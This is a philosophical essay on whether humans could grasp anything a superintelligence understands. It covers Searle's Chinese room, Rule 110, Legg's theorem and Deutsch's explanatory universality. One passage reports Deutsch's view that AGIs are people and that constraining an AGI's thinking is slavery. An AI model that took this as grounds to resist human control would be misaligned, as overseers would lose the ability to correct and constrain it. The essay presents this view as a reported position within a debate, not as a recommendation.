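The 2011 essay does not refute the bounded gap for AIs on ordinary chips, because it mainly distinguishes polynomial from exponential growth. A slowdown of 10¹⁵ is not exponential if it stays about the same however long the task is. By this standard, only the quantum AI is out of the clerk's reach. Aaronson acknowledges a weakness in the standard. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take about 10⁶⁰ steps to compute, which is also a constant, yet nobody thinks that a person who has learned the rules knows how to play perfectly. He answers that absurdly large constants are rare enough in practice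 for the theory to be useful. But when a person emulates an AI by hand, the difficulty comes entirely from the large constant.

A finite bound of this size therefore means only that a person with unlimited time and paper could finish any calculation done by an AI on ordinary chips. It gives no reason to expect that anyone will ever follow what such an AI does, and it is no evidence that the clock-speed slowdown is small.

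The slowdown also depends on which tools the clerk may use. Aaronson asks in a footnote why a person may legitimately use pencil and paper but not a computer. If the clerk may use a computer, he can run the model at full speed, and the slowdown falls from a factor of 10¹⁵ to a factor of one. Many people already run smaller language models on their laptops, and they have executed those programs as completely as the clerk would. If they still do not understand the models, the reason is not a lack of time to carry out the steps.

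## The objection that the argument proves too much

The argument's fourth premise is that whoever can execute a mind's computation can understand that mind. A person can run a language model on a laptop without understanding it, which is a problem for this premise. A defender might answer that the laptop, not the person, executes the computation. But an animal could carry out the steps of a computation itself, and nobody thinks it would come to understand us by doing so.

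### Animals that run programs

Anna Salamon raised this objection in her comment under *The Singularity Is Far*. The clearest meaning she could find for the claim that humans are Turing-complete was that people can emulate any Turing machine if they have some training and simple tools such as pen and paper. She thought this was probably true of mice too, and even of engineered micro-organisms, if someone gave them a device to record the results. She gave Rule 110 as an example of what a mouse might learn to run.

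Rule 110 takes a row of black and white cells and produces a new row beneath it. The colour of each new cell depends only on the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours, so there are eight cases.

| Three cells above | BBB | BBW | BWB | BWW | WBB | WBW | WWB | WWW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | W | B | B | W | B | B | B | W |

If you read black as 1 and white as 0, the bottom line is 01101110, which is binary for 110. A row with a single black cell leads to a row with two, then three, then black, black, white, black. Much further down, small patterns drift sideways and change when they collide. In *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004), Matthew Cook proved that these collisions can carry out any computation. A programmer encodes the program and its data in the starting row, then runs the program by applying the eight cases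 over and over.

So a mouse would have to learn only eight responses. A machine could show it three lights, switched on or off to match three neighbouring cells, and reward it for pressing a lever whenever the new cell should be black. The machine would then record the answer and move along by one cell. Aaronson wondered in his reply whether rats could learn exclusive or, the function that is true when exactly one of two things is true. The question matters because half of Rule 110 is exclusive or. When the left-hand cell is black, the new cell is black if exactly one of the other two is. But the psychologists Jerry Rudy and Robert Sutherland had already taught healthy rats something very similar in a 1989 experiment, by rewarding them for responding to a light or a tone but not to both together. Mice would make more mistakes than a clerk, but they could also repeat each step and take the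 majority answer, which would work as long as they were right more often than not.

Once an animal can run Rule 110, it can run any program encoded in the starting row. With enough time and patience, a dog could run Mathematica, a commercial program that does calculus. It would produce correct integrals without understanding calculus. A chimpanzee could run a detailed simulation of a human brain. If the simulated person explained what a mortgage is, the chimpanzee would eventually produce the explanation, one cell at a time. According to the fourth premise, the chimpanzee would then understand the person it was simulating.

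Some adults could learn to carry out the steps of a universal machine but cannot learn linear algebra from any teacher. If running a program were enough for understanding, they could come to understand linear algebra by executing a program that solves linear algebra problems.

If the premise were true, all of these animals and people would understand what they were running. They don't, so the premise is false. A defender could accept the strange conclusion and say that dogs, too, could understand everything if they had enough time. But then the argument would no longer address the worry that we will be like dogs next to a superintelligence, because dogs would already have the ability it attributes to us.

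### Language models as universal machines

Similar cases now exist among machines. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans connected the language model Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory, with the model doing the clerk's job and the memory serving as the paper. A simple program fetched text from the memory, put it into the model's prompt and stored the model's answer. Without changing the model's parameters, Schuurmans wrote prompts containing the rules of a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, and checked that the model gave the right answer in every case that could arise. There are finitely many cases, so if the model gets all of them right, it will get every step of every program right.

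In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini removed the separate memory. They let the model Gemini 1.5 Pro append its output to a text that it then continued reading, so the text served as the tape. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2024), Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues proved the more abstract result that one fixed model of the same general type could compute any computable function if it received the right prompt. They designed this model for the proof instead of training it on text.

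Nobody would infer from these results that Flan-U-PaLM, given enough time and memory, could understand anything a superintelligence understands. Later models solve mathematical problems far beyond its abilities, but they are no more universal. So universality doesn't measure the ability that separates a good mathematician from a poor one, or a later model from an earlier one.

### The Chinese room

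The philosopher John Searle had already described a human in this position in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to pass out, going only by the shapes of those that come in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's.

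One of the stories might be about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. If someone asked Searle in English whether the man ate the hamburger, he would say no and could explain why. If someone asked him in Chinese, he would hand back the correct answer without knowing that the story mentioned a hamburger.

Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, whether a person or a computer runs it. Many critics gave what he called the systems reply, that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system, which includes him, the rulebook and the paper, does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he would still not understand a word of Chinese. His critics replied that his brain would then support two minds that hardly communicated. One would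 understand Chinese and the other would speak English, and he could not translate "hamburger" from one to the other.

The bounded gap has a problem whether Searle or his critics are right. If Searle is right, nobody comes to understand anything by executing a program. If his critics are right, executing the superintelligence's program does produce understanding, but it belongs to the system made up of the person and the notebook. Egan said that "we" could come to grips with whatever the aliens told us, and by "we" he meant people, not a system that includes a notebook. The person is also replaceable. In Turing's relay, each clerk continues from the previous one's note, so the system could go on understanding something while every clerk in it changed, and a mouse could even take a turn.

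A similar dispute took place on a mailing list in 2002, several years before Aaronson and Egan stated their views. Lee Corbin's *Universality of Human Intelligence* (2002) defined a universally intelligent being as one that could understand anything given enough time. He thought most people reach this level at about 14 or 16, and said the conjecture reminded him of the Church-Turing thesis. Eugen Leitl (2002) objected that a dog given a billion years would "absolutely not" invent quantum physics.

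Yudkowsky's objection was closer to Searle's. He pointed out that even a simple processor is universal given unlimited memory and time, so a human who emulates a more intelligent mind is only doing a processor's job. The understanding would be in the notes, and he thought it would be "nowhere mirrored inside the human's actual mind". Unlike Searle, who thought biology made the difference, Yudkowsky held that a mind understands a pattern when one of its states represents the pattern explicitly. The clerk's mind represents only the current symbol and the current rule.

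Corbin agreed that simulating a mind is different from understanding it, but said this was beside the point because his imaginary human would do more than act as a Turing machine for a trillion years. So Corbin, the most careful defender of the bounded gap in this exchange, gave up the fourth premise straight away and then had to explain what else the human would be doing.

### What grasping requires

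Corbin compared his human to a mathematician who has worked through an extremely long proof. He required only that the mathematician had checked each step at some point and kept notes, not that they could remember the proof, reproduce it or answer every question about it. A child who multiplies 56,144 by 983 and gets 55,189,552 knows only that each step followed the method, "and that's all that matters". Talking to his human after a trillion years of work would be like talking to a librarian who could find any intermediate result.

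This describes following, which is more than running a program but less than grasping. The child has no idea why long multiplication works, and many people would say the child does not understand it.

The four-rule Turing machine, which adds a stroke to a row if the number of strokes is odd, shows what grasping adds. A clerk who is given 1,001 strokes has to move along the whole row before writing the extra one. Someone who notices that state B means "an odd number so far" can say at once that the machine will finish with 1,002. They have compressed every possible run into one sentence. They can also make the machine always leave an odd number by having it add the stroke in state A instead of state B. The clerk's instructions don't mention odd and even numbers, so he would not learn how to do this by running the machine for longer.

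People also have to fit what they grasp into a small working memory. Psychologists estimate that we can keep only about four separate items in mind at once, though one item may stand for a whole group of things. William Chase and Herbert Simon demonstrated this grouping, called chunking, in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed players a position from a real game, with about 25 pieces, for five seconds. A master could put about 16 pieces back in the right place and a beginner about four. The master lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random, because it came from years of learning to see familiar groups of pieces as single units rather than from a better memory in general.

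Corbin and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much chunking can help a human understand. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that uses two concepts as easily as a chess player uses a pin or a fork, though each concept has more parts than a human brain can represent at once. He thought a human who simulated this superintelligence would never form either concept, even with unlimited time to examine the state of its program. In his view, the patterns that humans can break into human-sized pieces are a tiny subset of all the patterns a larger mind could use.

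Corbin answered with a dilemma. If X has parts that explain it, a patient human can learn the parts, then the parts of those parts, and write down how they fit together. If it doesn't, X is only a long list, and the list is all the superintelligence has too. He compared the second case to the chess ending in which a king, rook and bishop play against a king and two knights. Computers have solved it by exhaustive search, and some of the wins take more than 200 moves, but he doubted that anyone, human or machine, could say why the moves work. He asked why a superintelligence with such a list in fast memory should count as understanding it if a human with the same list in a notebook does not.

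There may be cases in between, where a pattern has structure but its parts mean little until someone considers them together. Suppose you have a photograph of a friend as a list of a million brightness values. You have all the information in the picture and could check the brightness of any dot, but you won't recognise your friend from the list. If you drew the dots on paper, you would, because the human brain is good at recognising faces. A superintelligence might have concepts that no drawing or diagram would put into a form that suits our brains.

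Still, people can sometimes find another route to understanding. In another message to the list, Yudkowsky asked whether someone with no visual cortex could comprehend a picture by M. C. Escher, and answered that they could only do so intellectually, as a problem about which constraints are compatible. Such a person could read that every step of a staircase leads up to the next and that the last step leads to the first, and could work out that nobody could build it. This reasoning does explain why the staircase is impossible. By contrast, Yudkowsky said that tracing a visual cortex neuron by neuron would give only "distant causal comprehension".

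Neither of them could settle whether humans have a route to every graspable pattern. Yudkowsky gave no argument for the size of his "tiny subset", and even if he is right about all possible patterns, those found in nature might be unusually easy for us. Anders Sandberg (2002) noted that mathematics covers much of physics in a form that seems to fit human brains, especially with pen and paper to extend our working memory, but that it has difficulty with complex systems. Yudkowsky also could not win the argument by describing a concept too big for humans, since anyone who understood the description would have refuted him.

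### Legg's theorem

Yudkowsky also sketched a more mathematical argument. Every pattern has a shortest program that describes it, and if that program is larger than the human brain, he thought no human could understand the pattern as a whole. Sandberg agreed that some things are too complicated to fit in any finite mind, but said that understanding is always relative to a level of detail. A rabbit understands carrots well enough to dig them up and eat them, while a biologist also understands their genes and chemistry. We understand a good deal about hurricanes without storing the position of every drop of water.

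Size isn't the only obstacle. A language model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters has far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, so by this crude count it would fit in someone's head. But people have no way of loading it in, and Searle's example of a man who memorises a rulebook suggests that they wouldn't understand it if they did.

In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg studied predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit each time. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a predictor or a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

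The proof uses a program that contradicts the predictor. For example, a simple predictor might guess 0 first and then always guess that the last digit will repeat. We can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong by writing down the opposite of each guess. The first guess is 0, so we write 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so we write 0, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. A better predictor that also detects alternation would learn this sequence, but we could construct another that it gets wrong. In each case, the program that generates the sequence consists of a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Therefore, no predictor can learn all the sequences that are slightly more complex than it is.

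This result is a problem for Aaronson's analogy. A person with a pencil has already reached the limit of what can be computed, but programs that predict have no such limit, because for any predictor there is another that learns everything the first one does and more. If understanding is more like prediction than like computation, universality is the wrong comparison.

However, the theorem does not show that a superintelligence could understand things that humans cannot. Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough, and the one he constructed is surprisingly unintelligent. It contains a large number h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce digits forever. To guess the next digit, the predictor runs all the programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough digits, picks one that agrees with the sequence so far, and copies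 its next digit. It eventually stops making mistakes. Apart from h, which takes about n bits to write down, the predictor is a short set of instructions.

So all the extra complexity could be one piece of information, and the bounded gap allows a superintelligence to have more information than we do. A person who learned h from someone else could run the same predictor, though slowly. The extra information has to come from outside, as when Egan's aliens tell us what they know. A bigger notebook would not be enough by itself, because the theorem already assumes that the predictor can consult every digit so far. The example also shows how different prediction can be from grasping, since the predictor tries every program in turn and cannot explain anything.

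The theorem is also a worst-case result. It covers sequences that someone could construct to defeat a given predictor, and nothing suggests that natural sequences are built this way. Legg also proved that, for any fixed set of mathematical axioms, there is a level of power beyond which those axioms cannot be used to prove how powerful a predictor is. This limits what people can know about very powerful predictors, but it equally limits a superintelligence that relies on the same axioms.

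### Ways to exclude the animals

A defender of the bounded gap needs to find a condition that humans meet and dogs do not, then show that anyone who meets it can understand whatever a superintelligence understands.

One possible answer is to count only beings that can find and choose programs for themselves. The mouse's trainer, not the mouse, chose Rule 110, arranged the rewards and encoded the program. This criterion excludes the mouse, the dog, the chimpanzee and the processor. It is stricter than Aaronson's suggestion that humans differ from rats because you can feed an arbitrary program into a human, since you can also feed one into a laptop.

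But finding a program is easy for anyone with unlimited time. A clerk can list all possible programs in order of length, run the first for one step, then the first two for one more step each, then the first three, and so on. A program that never stops does not hold up the others, so he eventually reaches every step of every program, including the superintelligence's. A mouse could do this too, because the procedure is a program. The hard part is recognising which program is worth having, and why. If "choosing" a program means choosing it for good reasons, a being that meets the condition already understands what the program does, and the defender has assumed the ability that the argument was supposed to establish.

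The condition would also exclude the people the thesis is meant to describe, because Egan's listener does not discover the aliens' knowledge, and someone who emulates a superintelligence gets the program from its makers. Corbin said he had always meant that people could understand a theorem, not create its proof, and he called creativity "a much less certain terrain".

Another candidate is Egan's own wording. In *Interview with Greg Egan*, the beings on an equal footing with us are those that have "mastered abstract reasoning", which is a narrower group than those that can run programs. Corbin similarly said that language played an "absolutely key role", because people condense their conclusions into sentences and then build on them. This condition excludes the animals for a plausible reason. A notebook helps a person because the person can read an earlier conclusion and reason from it, whereas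 a dog can at most copy the marks. (Deutsch excludes animals on the related ground that they do not create explanations.)

The drawback is that the theorems about Turing completeness no longer support the thesis. Nobody has defined mastery of abstract reasoning precisely enough to prove anything similar about it. It might come in degrees, as mastery of chess does, or there might be further thresholds above it. By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee could have argued that apes had crossed the threshold of tool use and were therefore on an equal footing with any other being that had mastered tools.

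John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, tried to make the idea more precise by separating universality in computation from universality in learning, which he described as the ability to improve oneself without limit. He first gave the case against human universality. Chimpanzees will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and the concepts that any animal can form are clearly limited. Humans are animals too, and much of our learning follows a fixed programme that ends in maturity. Any system that learns quickly must also favour some hypotheses over others from the start, which makes it worse at learning things that do not fit its bias.

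On the other side, Hall pointed out that humans have spread over the whole planet with almost the same genes as chimpanzees, which suggested to him that our ancestors crossed a mental threshold. He also noted that although we cannot visualise four-dimensional objects, we can learn to represent them in other ways and predict their properties, and that this gets easier with practice. The argument he found most convincing was that there seems to be no upper limit on what scientists can learn collectively, even though each scientist has one.

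Hall's evidence supports a large difference between humans and other animals, but it does not show that there are no further differences of the same kind above us, because our success compared with chimpanzees would look the same either way. His favourite argument also raises the systems reply again. If the scientific community is universal and its members are not, the understanding may belong to the community, with its libraries and instruments, while no individual grasps the whole. Hall thought that the average person might fall just short of universality and that only about one in a hundred needed to innovate, whereas Corbin had put most teenagers above the threshold. Without an agreed test, neither can show where the threshold lies, or that it exists.

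The remaining condition, based on the lesson of the Chinese room, is that someone must hold the understanding in their own head. This excludes both the clerk and the animals, since neither represents what the program is doing. The person would also have to be able to use the idea in their own thinking, because Searle could memorise the rulebook without understanding Chinese.

This is the closest of these conditions to what we ordinarily mean by grasping, but it has awkward results for human knowledge. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of one part of algebra, takes up more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. Nobody has all of it in mind at once, though specialists understand the plan and can look up the parts. If we allow them to look things up, we have to answer Corbin's question about why a list in a notebook should count for less than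 a list in fast memory. One possible answer is that a person can rely on a notebook for details that can be taken up one at a time, but must hold the parts in mind when they have to be considered together.

If that is right, the thesis has a more serious problem, because it assumes that a better memory doesn't change what a mind can understand. If grasping an idea depends on how much a mind can hold at once, a mind with a large enough working memory could understand things that people can't. A defender would have to show that people can always break a large idea into pieces small enough to hold in mind.

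People might also enlarge their own working memory. Rafal Smigrodzki (2002) agreed with Yudkowsky about the limits of the present human brain, but thought humans differed from dogs because they could deliberately improve their own intelligence. He thought that, given enough time, they could rebuild themselves until they understood anything that could be understood. He acknowledged that someone might refuse to call the result human understanding, and replied that our successors would be continuing a human will to understand. The capacity for self-improvement does exclude dogs, but a defender who relies on it concedes that people cannot understand everything with their present brains, however much time and paper they have.

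## Whether any explanation is closed to the human mind

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch defends the bounded gap by arguing that people can understand anything that has an explanation. He doesn't assume that whoever executes a mind's program understands it. His thesis, explanatory universality, is about minds that create and criticise explanations, so a mouse or a clerk who only follows instructions is not a counterexample.

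### Deutsch's dilemma

The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains are too slow or hold too little, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no amount of speed or memory would help, he thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". A realm that only superhumans can explain seems to him as arbitrary as the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Persephone has to spend part of the year in the underworld.

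The second half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks. Chimpanzees will never explain thunderstorms, but thunderstorms have an explanation and aren't supernatural. Rees could likewise claim that we can't explain some process that aliens understand, without claiming that it has no explanation.

Deutsch also has a better argument, about method. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what could falsify the idea that all interesting problems are soluble, and Deutsch admitted that no experiment could. But he thinks claims of insolubility are bad explanations, because people can make them about anything. By the same reasoning, Deutsch could claim that somebody had just replaced Patel with a robot that recites prearranged lines. Anyone who calls a problem insoluble should be able to show why, as mathematicians can for undecidable propositions. Deutsch added that even undecidability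 might not stop us from understanding nature. If a law of physics contained a function that no computer could evaluate, physicists could call it f(x) and study its properties, though they could not always use it to make predictions.

This is a good reason to keep working on a hard problem instead of declaring it closed. It has less bearing on whether closed problems exist. Someone can infer from the limits of every other species that ours probably has limits too, without declaring any particular problem hopeless.

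### One jump to universality

Deutsch's positive case begins with a pattern he sees in the history of technology. A system improves gradually for some limited purpose, and then a small change makes it capable of everything in its domain. He calls this the jump to universality. Numerals are one of his examples. To write a million in ordinary Roman numerals you need a thousand Ms, and inventing a new symbol for a million only moves the problem to larger numbers. But once a digit's value depends on its place, ten digits are enough to write every whole number, so no later system can write more of them.

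Deutsch thinks our ancestors made a similar jump from copying to explaining. An ape can learn to crack nuts by noticing which actions recur and in what order, without any idea why the other ape does them. The psychologist Richard Byrne calls this behaviour parsing. A human who copies a hunter tries to guess what the hunter is aiming at, and that guess is a small explanation. Deutsch suggests that this ability spread because it helped people learn the customs of their group accurately, and that for most of prehistory hardly anyone used it to invent things. But a person who can guess an explanation, find fault with it and try another can do so on any subject, including their own ways of thinking. So Deutsch doubts that any being could explain some things but be forever unable to explain others.

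Deutsch writes that intermediate levels of universality are conceivable, and that he assumes only "tentatively" that there are none. The LessWrong forum commenter alanf cited this passage to show that Deutsch does not equate explaining with computing. Deutsch therefore avoids the mistake in the fourth premise, but this also means that the theorems about Turing machines cannot show that humans are universal explainers.

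The example of numerals also shows that a system can be universal in one domain and miss most of a larger one. Place notation can express every whole number, but it can't express one third exactly, because that would take endless 3s after the decimal point. Fractions can express one third but not the square root of two. People who had only ever counted whole objects might not suspect that other numbers existed. The agreement between independent definitions of computation suggests that computation has a natural boundary, but nobody has found independent definitions of explanation that agree in this way.

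Patel challenged the claim that animals do not explain anything. He described a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps on a door handle, though it has never seen another cat do this. The cat seems to be testing a theory about the handle. Deutsch answered that the knowledge is in the cat's genes. He said a wolf's inherited program also lets it run through a pattern of trees that no wolf has ever seen, in a way that robots still can't match. But a dog caught in a bush, he said, can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making things worse for a moment in order to get out. He added that animals can't tell stories, even though they can act out a chase more complicated than any story told round a campfire.

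He also argued that the wolf is not creative because its program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. This can't be the whole test, because on his own view a human mind is a program too, and an exact copy of it in exactly the same circumstances would presumably do the same thing. He must be distinguishing knowledge that is new to the individual from knowledge that came with its genes. The cat on the worktop is a hard case because an observer can't easily tell which kind of knowledge it is using.

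If explaining is all or nothing, any AI that can explain things is the same kind of being as we are. Deutsch calls such a system an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and he told Patel that AGIs and humans would have the same range. *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a discussion with him in Cambridge, reports his conclusions that AGIs are people and that trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery. It also reports that he does not count progress in today's AI as progress towards AGI, because he regards a program that does what its makers specify as the opposite of a mind that thinks for itself.

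He has since discussed how we might recognise AGI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a conversation on 24 September 2025 in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked about a future model that solves quantum gravity. Altman's test was that the model should also be able to explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing. He said that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is mainly a matter of choosing motivations. (The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists him as the speaker at a discussion in July 2026 on the limitations of large language models.)

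Altman's test works only if people can follow the model's story. A mind whose reasons we could not understand would fail the test, or would pass by telling a simpler story than the true one. So we could use the test to identify an AI that explains things as we do, but not to find out whether another AI understood more than it could explain to us.

### Adults who struggle with a deposit slip

Patel's hardest question was whether people with very low literacy could explain quantum computing and, if they can't, whether explanatory universality fails. He said that 21 to 24% of Americans fall into the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which he took to mean that they cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip.

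Deutsch answered that some people have brain damage so severe that they can't do what an ape can, and that they would need their hardware repaired. But he thought anything affecting 24% of the population was "definitely software". His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to learn it. Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He said that people who can't read a driving licence are similarly living in a different culture. They would have to learn much more than a language to understand quantum computers, but when Patel asked whether they could, he said yes.

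The survey supports Deutsch more than Patel realised. Irwin Kirsch and colleagues reported in *Adult Literacy in America* (1993) that many people at the lowest level could total an entry on a deposit slip, though others could not. About a quarter of the people at that level were immigrants, many of whom may still have been learning English, and nearly two thirds had not finished school. These are the sorts of causes Deutsch had in mind. However, the survey doesn't show what any of these people could learn with better teaching, and learning quantum computing is much harder than totalling a deposit slip.

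Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, which is about as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch had already said that software can be genetic too, and that genetic does not mean unchangeable. He replied that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that identical twins share, and that their treatment of the child might then affect its IQ.

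Deutsch's reply is poor by his own standards, because an unknown trait that affects parents without their noticing could explain away almost any correlation, just as the robot story could explain away anything Patel said. But the twin studies don't refute Deutsch either. They measure how people differ on tests, and two people can learn at very different speeds even if each could eventually learn everything the other can. The trouble with Deutsch's position is that he can attribute any failure to learn to a lack of desire, the wrong culture, or a damaged brain. It is hard to say what he would accept as evidence that someone had tried properly and reached a limit.

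### Finite memory and fixed structure

Critics also object that comparing the brain to a universal machine overstates what the brain can do. A universal machine has unlimited memory, and a programmer can wipe it and load something else. Nobody can do that to a brain, which may have built-in ways of sorting the world that learning cannot remove. If one of these kept us from understanding something, it might also keep us from noticing that we were missing anything.

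Deutsch thinks we could augment the brain. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than we do, we can use the same technology to speed ourselves up. He extends this to specialised parts of the brain. Suppose that mathematical insight, or love, depends on a particular piece of tissue that someone is born without. That tissue affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would give the person the missing ability. By this reasoning, if an AI had special hardware for understanding things that we can't, we could attach an equivalent to ourselves.

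*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a critique of Deutsch, argues that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence, so it would not show that humans as they are can understand everything. Deutsch could answer that people already change a great deal without becoming something else. A five-year-old who can't follow calculus can grow into an adult who does, and she is still the same person. But this sort of continuity is too weak a test, because an unbroken line of parents and children also connects us to the ancestors we share with chimpanzees, and nobody concludes that those ancestors could understand calculus.

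So the reply from augmentation, like Smigrodzki's appeal to self-improvement, doesn't show what people could understand with their present brains.

In another comment, alanf made an argument that does not rely on augmentation. He argued that if people learn how to write AGIs, they will be able to simulate them, so memory and speed will not limit human understanding. He assumed that people must understand an AGI to make one. But engineers make a language model by writing a training procedure that adjusts its parameters automatically, and they can't fully explain the result.

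### Problems, mysteries and closure

Several philosophers think there are explanations that humans will never be able to understand. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) examine this group, nicknamed the new mysterians, in *The end of science?*. The linguist Noam Chomsky is the best known of them. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he distinguished problems, which our minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. A rat, for example, can learn many mazes, but it will never learn one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction, because it can't form the concept of a prime.

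Chomsky argues that what enables us to learn also limits what we can understand, which is a stronger argument than the observation that brains are finite. Children learn a language quickly from scattered examples, and he explains this by an inborn faculty that allows only certain kinds of grammar. The same restriction would make it very hard for them to learn an artificial language of another kind. He thinks we have a similar faculty for forming scientific theories. Infinitely many theories would fit the limited evidence scientists have, but this faculty favours some kinds from the start, which lets them arrive at a good one. A mind without any such bias would get nowhere, so any mind that can learn must have limits.

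The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied this to any mind. Every finite system has a structure that determines which representations it can handle, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He considered the idea of an unbounded mind incoherent. Steven Pinker added an evolutionary reason for such limits. Brains use a lot of energy, and natural selection would not have favored abilities that did not help our ancestors survive and reproduce.

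If Fodor is right, there would be some thoughts that even a superintelligence could not think, so it would not be all-seeing. But these need not be the same thoughts that humans cannot think, so this limit does not support Deutsch's position.

Colin McGinn, who coined the term cognitive closure, made the most detailed argument about a particular case. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he assumed that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, and asked how we could form a concept of it. We know our experiences through introspection, which doesn't show us neurons, and we don't find experiences when we look at a brain. He thought we couldn't infer the property the way physicists inferred unseen atoms, because a theory that explains what we observe in the brain needs only additional physical concepts and never has to mention experience.

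He later proposed a general reason. People understand things by breaking them into elements and finding laws for how the elements combine. This works for chemistry and grammar, but in McGinn's view consciousness is not made up of brain parts in this way. If he is right, Corbin's method of learning the parts, then the parts of those parts, has at least one exception. McGinn thought a different kind of mind might find the answer easy, and he did not claim that consciousness is supernatural or even especially complicated.

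This directly answers Deutsch's dilemma by describing a barrier that is neither a shortage of memory nor a gap in nature, but the evidence for it is weak. Boudry and colleagues note that McGinn's argument that the theory is inaccessible relies on how confused we feel when we think about the subject. Physicists were similarly confused about quantum mechanics and still produced a theory that makes extremely accurate predictions.

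Daniel Dennett made another objection in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A monkey can understand neither a question about electrons nor its answer, so it isn't puzzled. Consciousness does puzzle us, which suggests that our situation differs from the monkey's. Dennett's objection counts against the mysterians' examples, because we can ask about anything they can name as a mystery. But it also implies that we couldn't even ask about a truly closed subject. We might learn that such a subject exists only by watching another mind succeed at things we couldn't make sense of.

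### From chimpanzee to human

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He supports the idea with cases in which people lack one specific ability. Someone with congenital amusia can't recognise or hum a simple tune, though they may be otherwise normal. A healthy brain therefore has special circuits for music as well as general processing power. Bostrom infers that there may be other talents that no human has, because the circuits for them never evolved. An AI with such circuits might do things we can't, even if it had no more computing power than we do.

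The difference between humans and chimpanzees is a larger example. Our ancestors separated from theirs roughly six or seven million years ago. Where the two genomes align, only a little over 1% of the letters differ, and our brains are about three times as large. Yet chimpanzees have no mathematics, law or physics. If such modest changes to a brain made so many new subjects possible, further changes might add more, and AI designers can try much larger changes than evolution made.

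Those changes may not have been mainly architectural. Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. If the increase in size mattered most, then a difference in quantity changed what the animal could understand. That would count against the bounded gap, which assumes that extra memory and speed don't have this effect.

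Deutsch denies that brain size explains the difference between human and ape minds. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a fully human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. He admitted that apes have far less memory, but pointed out that people don't use all of theirs at once. For example, he wasn't using his ability to play the piano while he talked to Patel. He also thought the experiment would be highly immoral, because it would create a person inside inadequate hardware.

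Experience with apes doesn't settle Deutsch's claim. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace et al., 1979) describes a chimpanzee called Nim who learned more than a hundred signs. When he strung more of them together, he mostly repeated himself instead of saying more. Teaching was not enough for Nim, but Deutsch was talking about rewriting the brain cell by cell. Nobody knows how to do that, so for now his claim remains a guess.

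People who expect a mind to stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees are extending a series, which needs more than one step. Mice can do less than chimpanzees, but they don't stand to chimpanzees as chimpanzees stand to us, because chimpanzees have no explanations for mice to fail to follow. If explaining began with humans, there has been only one step, from no explanations to some. The comparison with chimpanzees would then give no more reason to expect a second step than the invention of writing gives to expect something that stands to writing as writing stands to having no records. But if apes have a little of what we have a lot of, as Patel's cat may have even less, then the series is real and we have no reason to think it ends with us.

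### Would it be a coincidence?

Human brains stopped growing at a size that suited our ancestors' food supply and pelvises, long before anyone studied physics. If there is a highest level of understanding, above which minds differ only in speed and memory, it would be remarkable luck for our brains to have stopped growing just as we reached it. A more ordinary assumption is that there are many levels, and that hominids climbed until they reached the one where civilisation becomes possible. Culture then changed too fast for biology to go further. Bostrom describes us as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", since we filled that role as soon as any species could.

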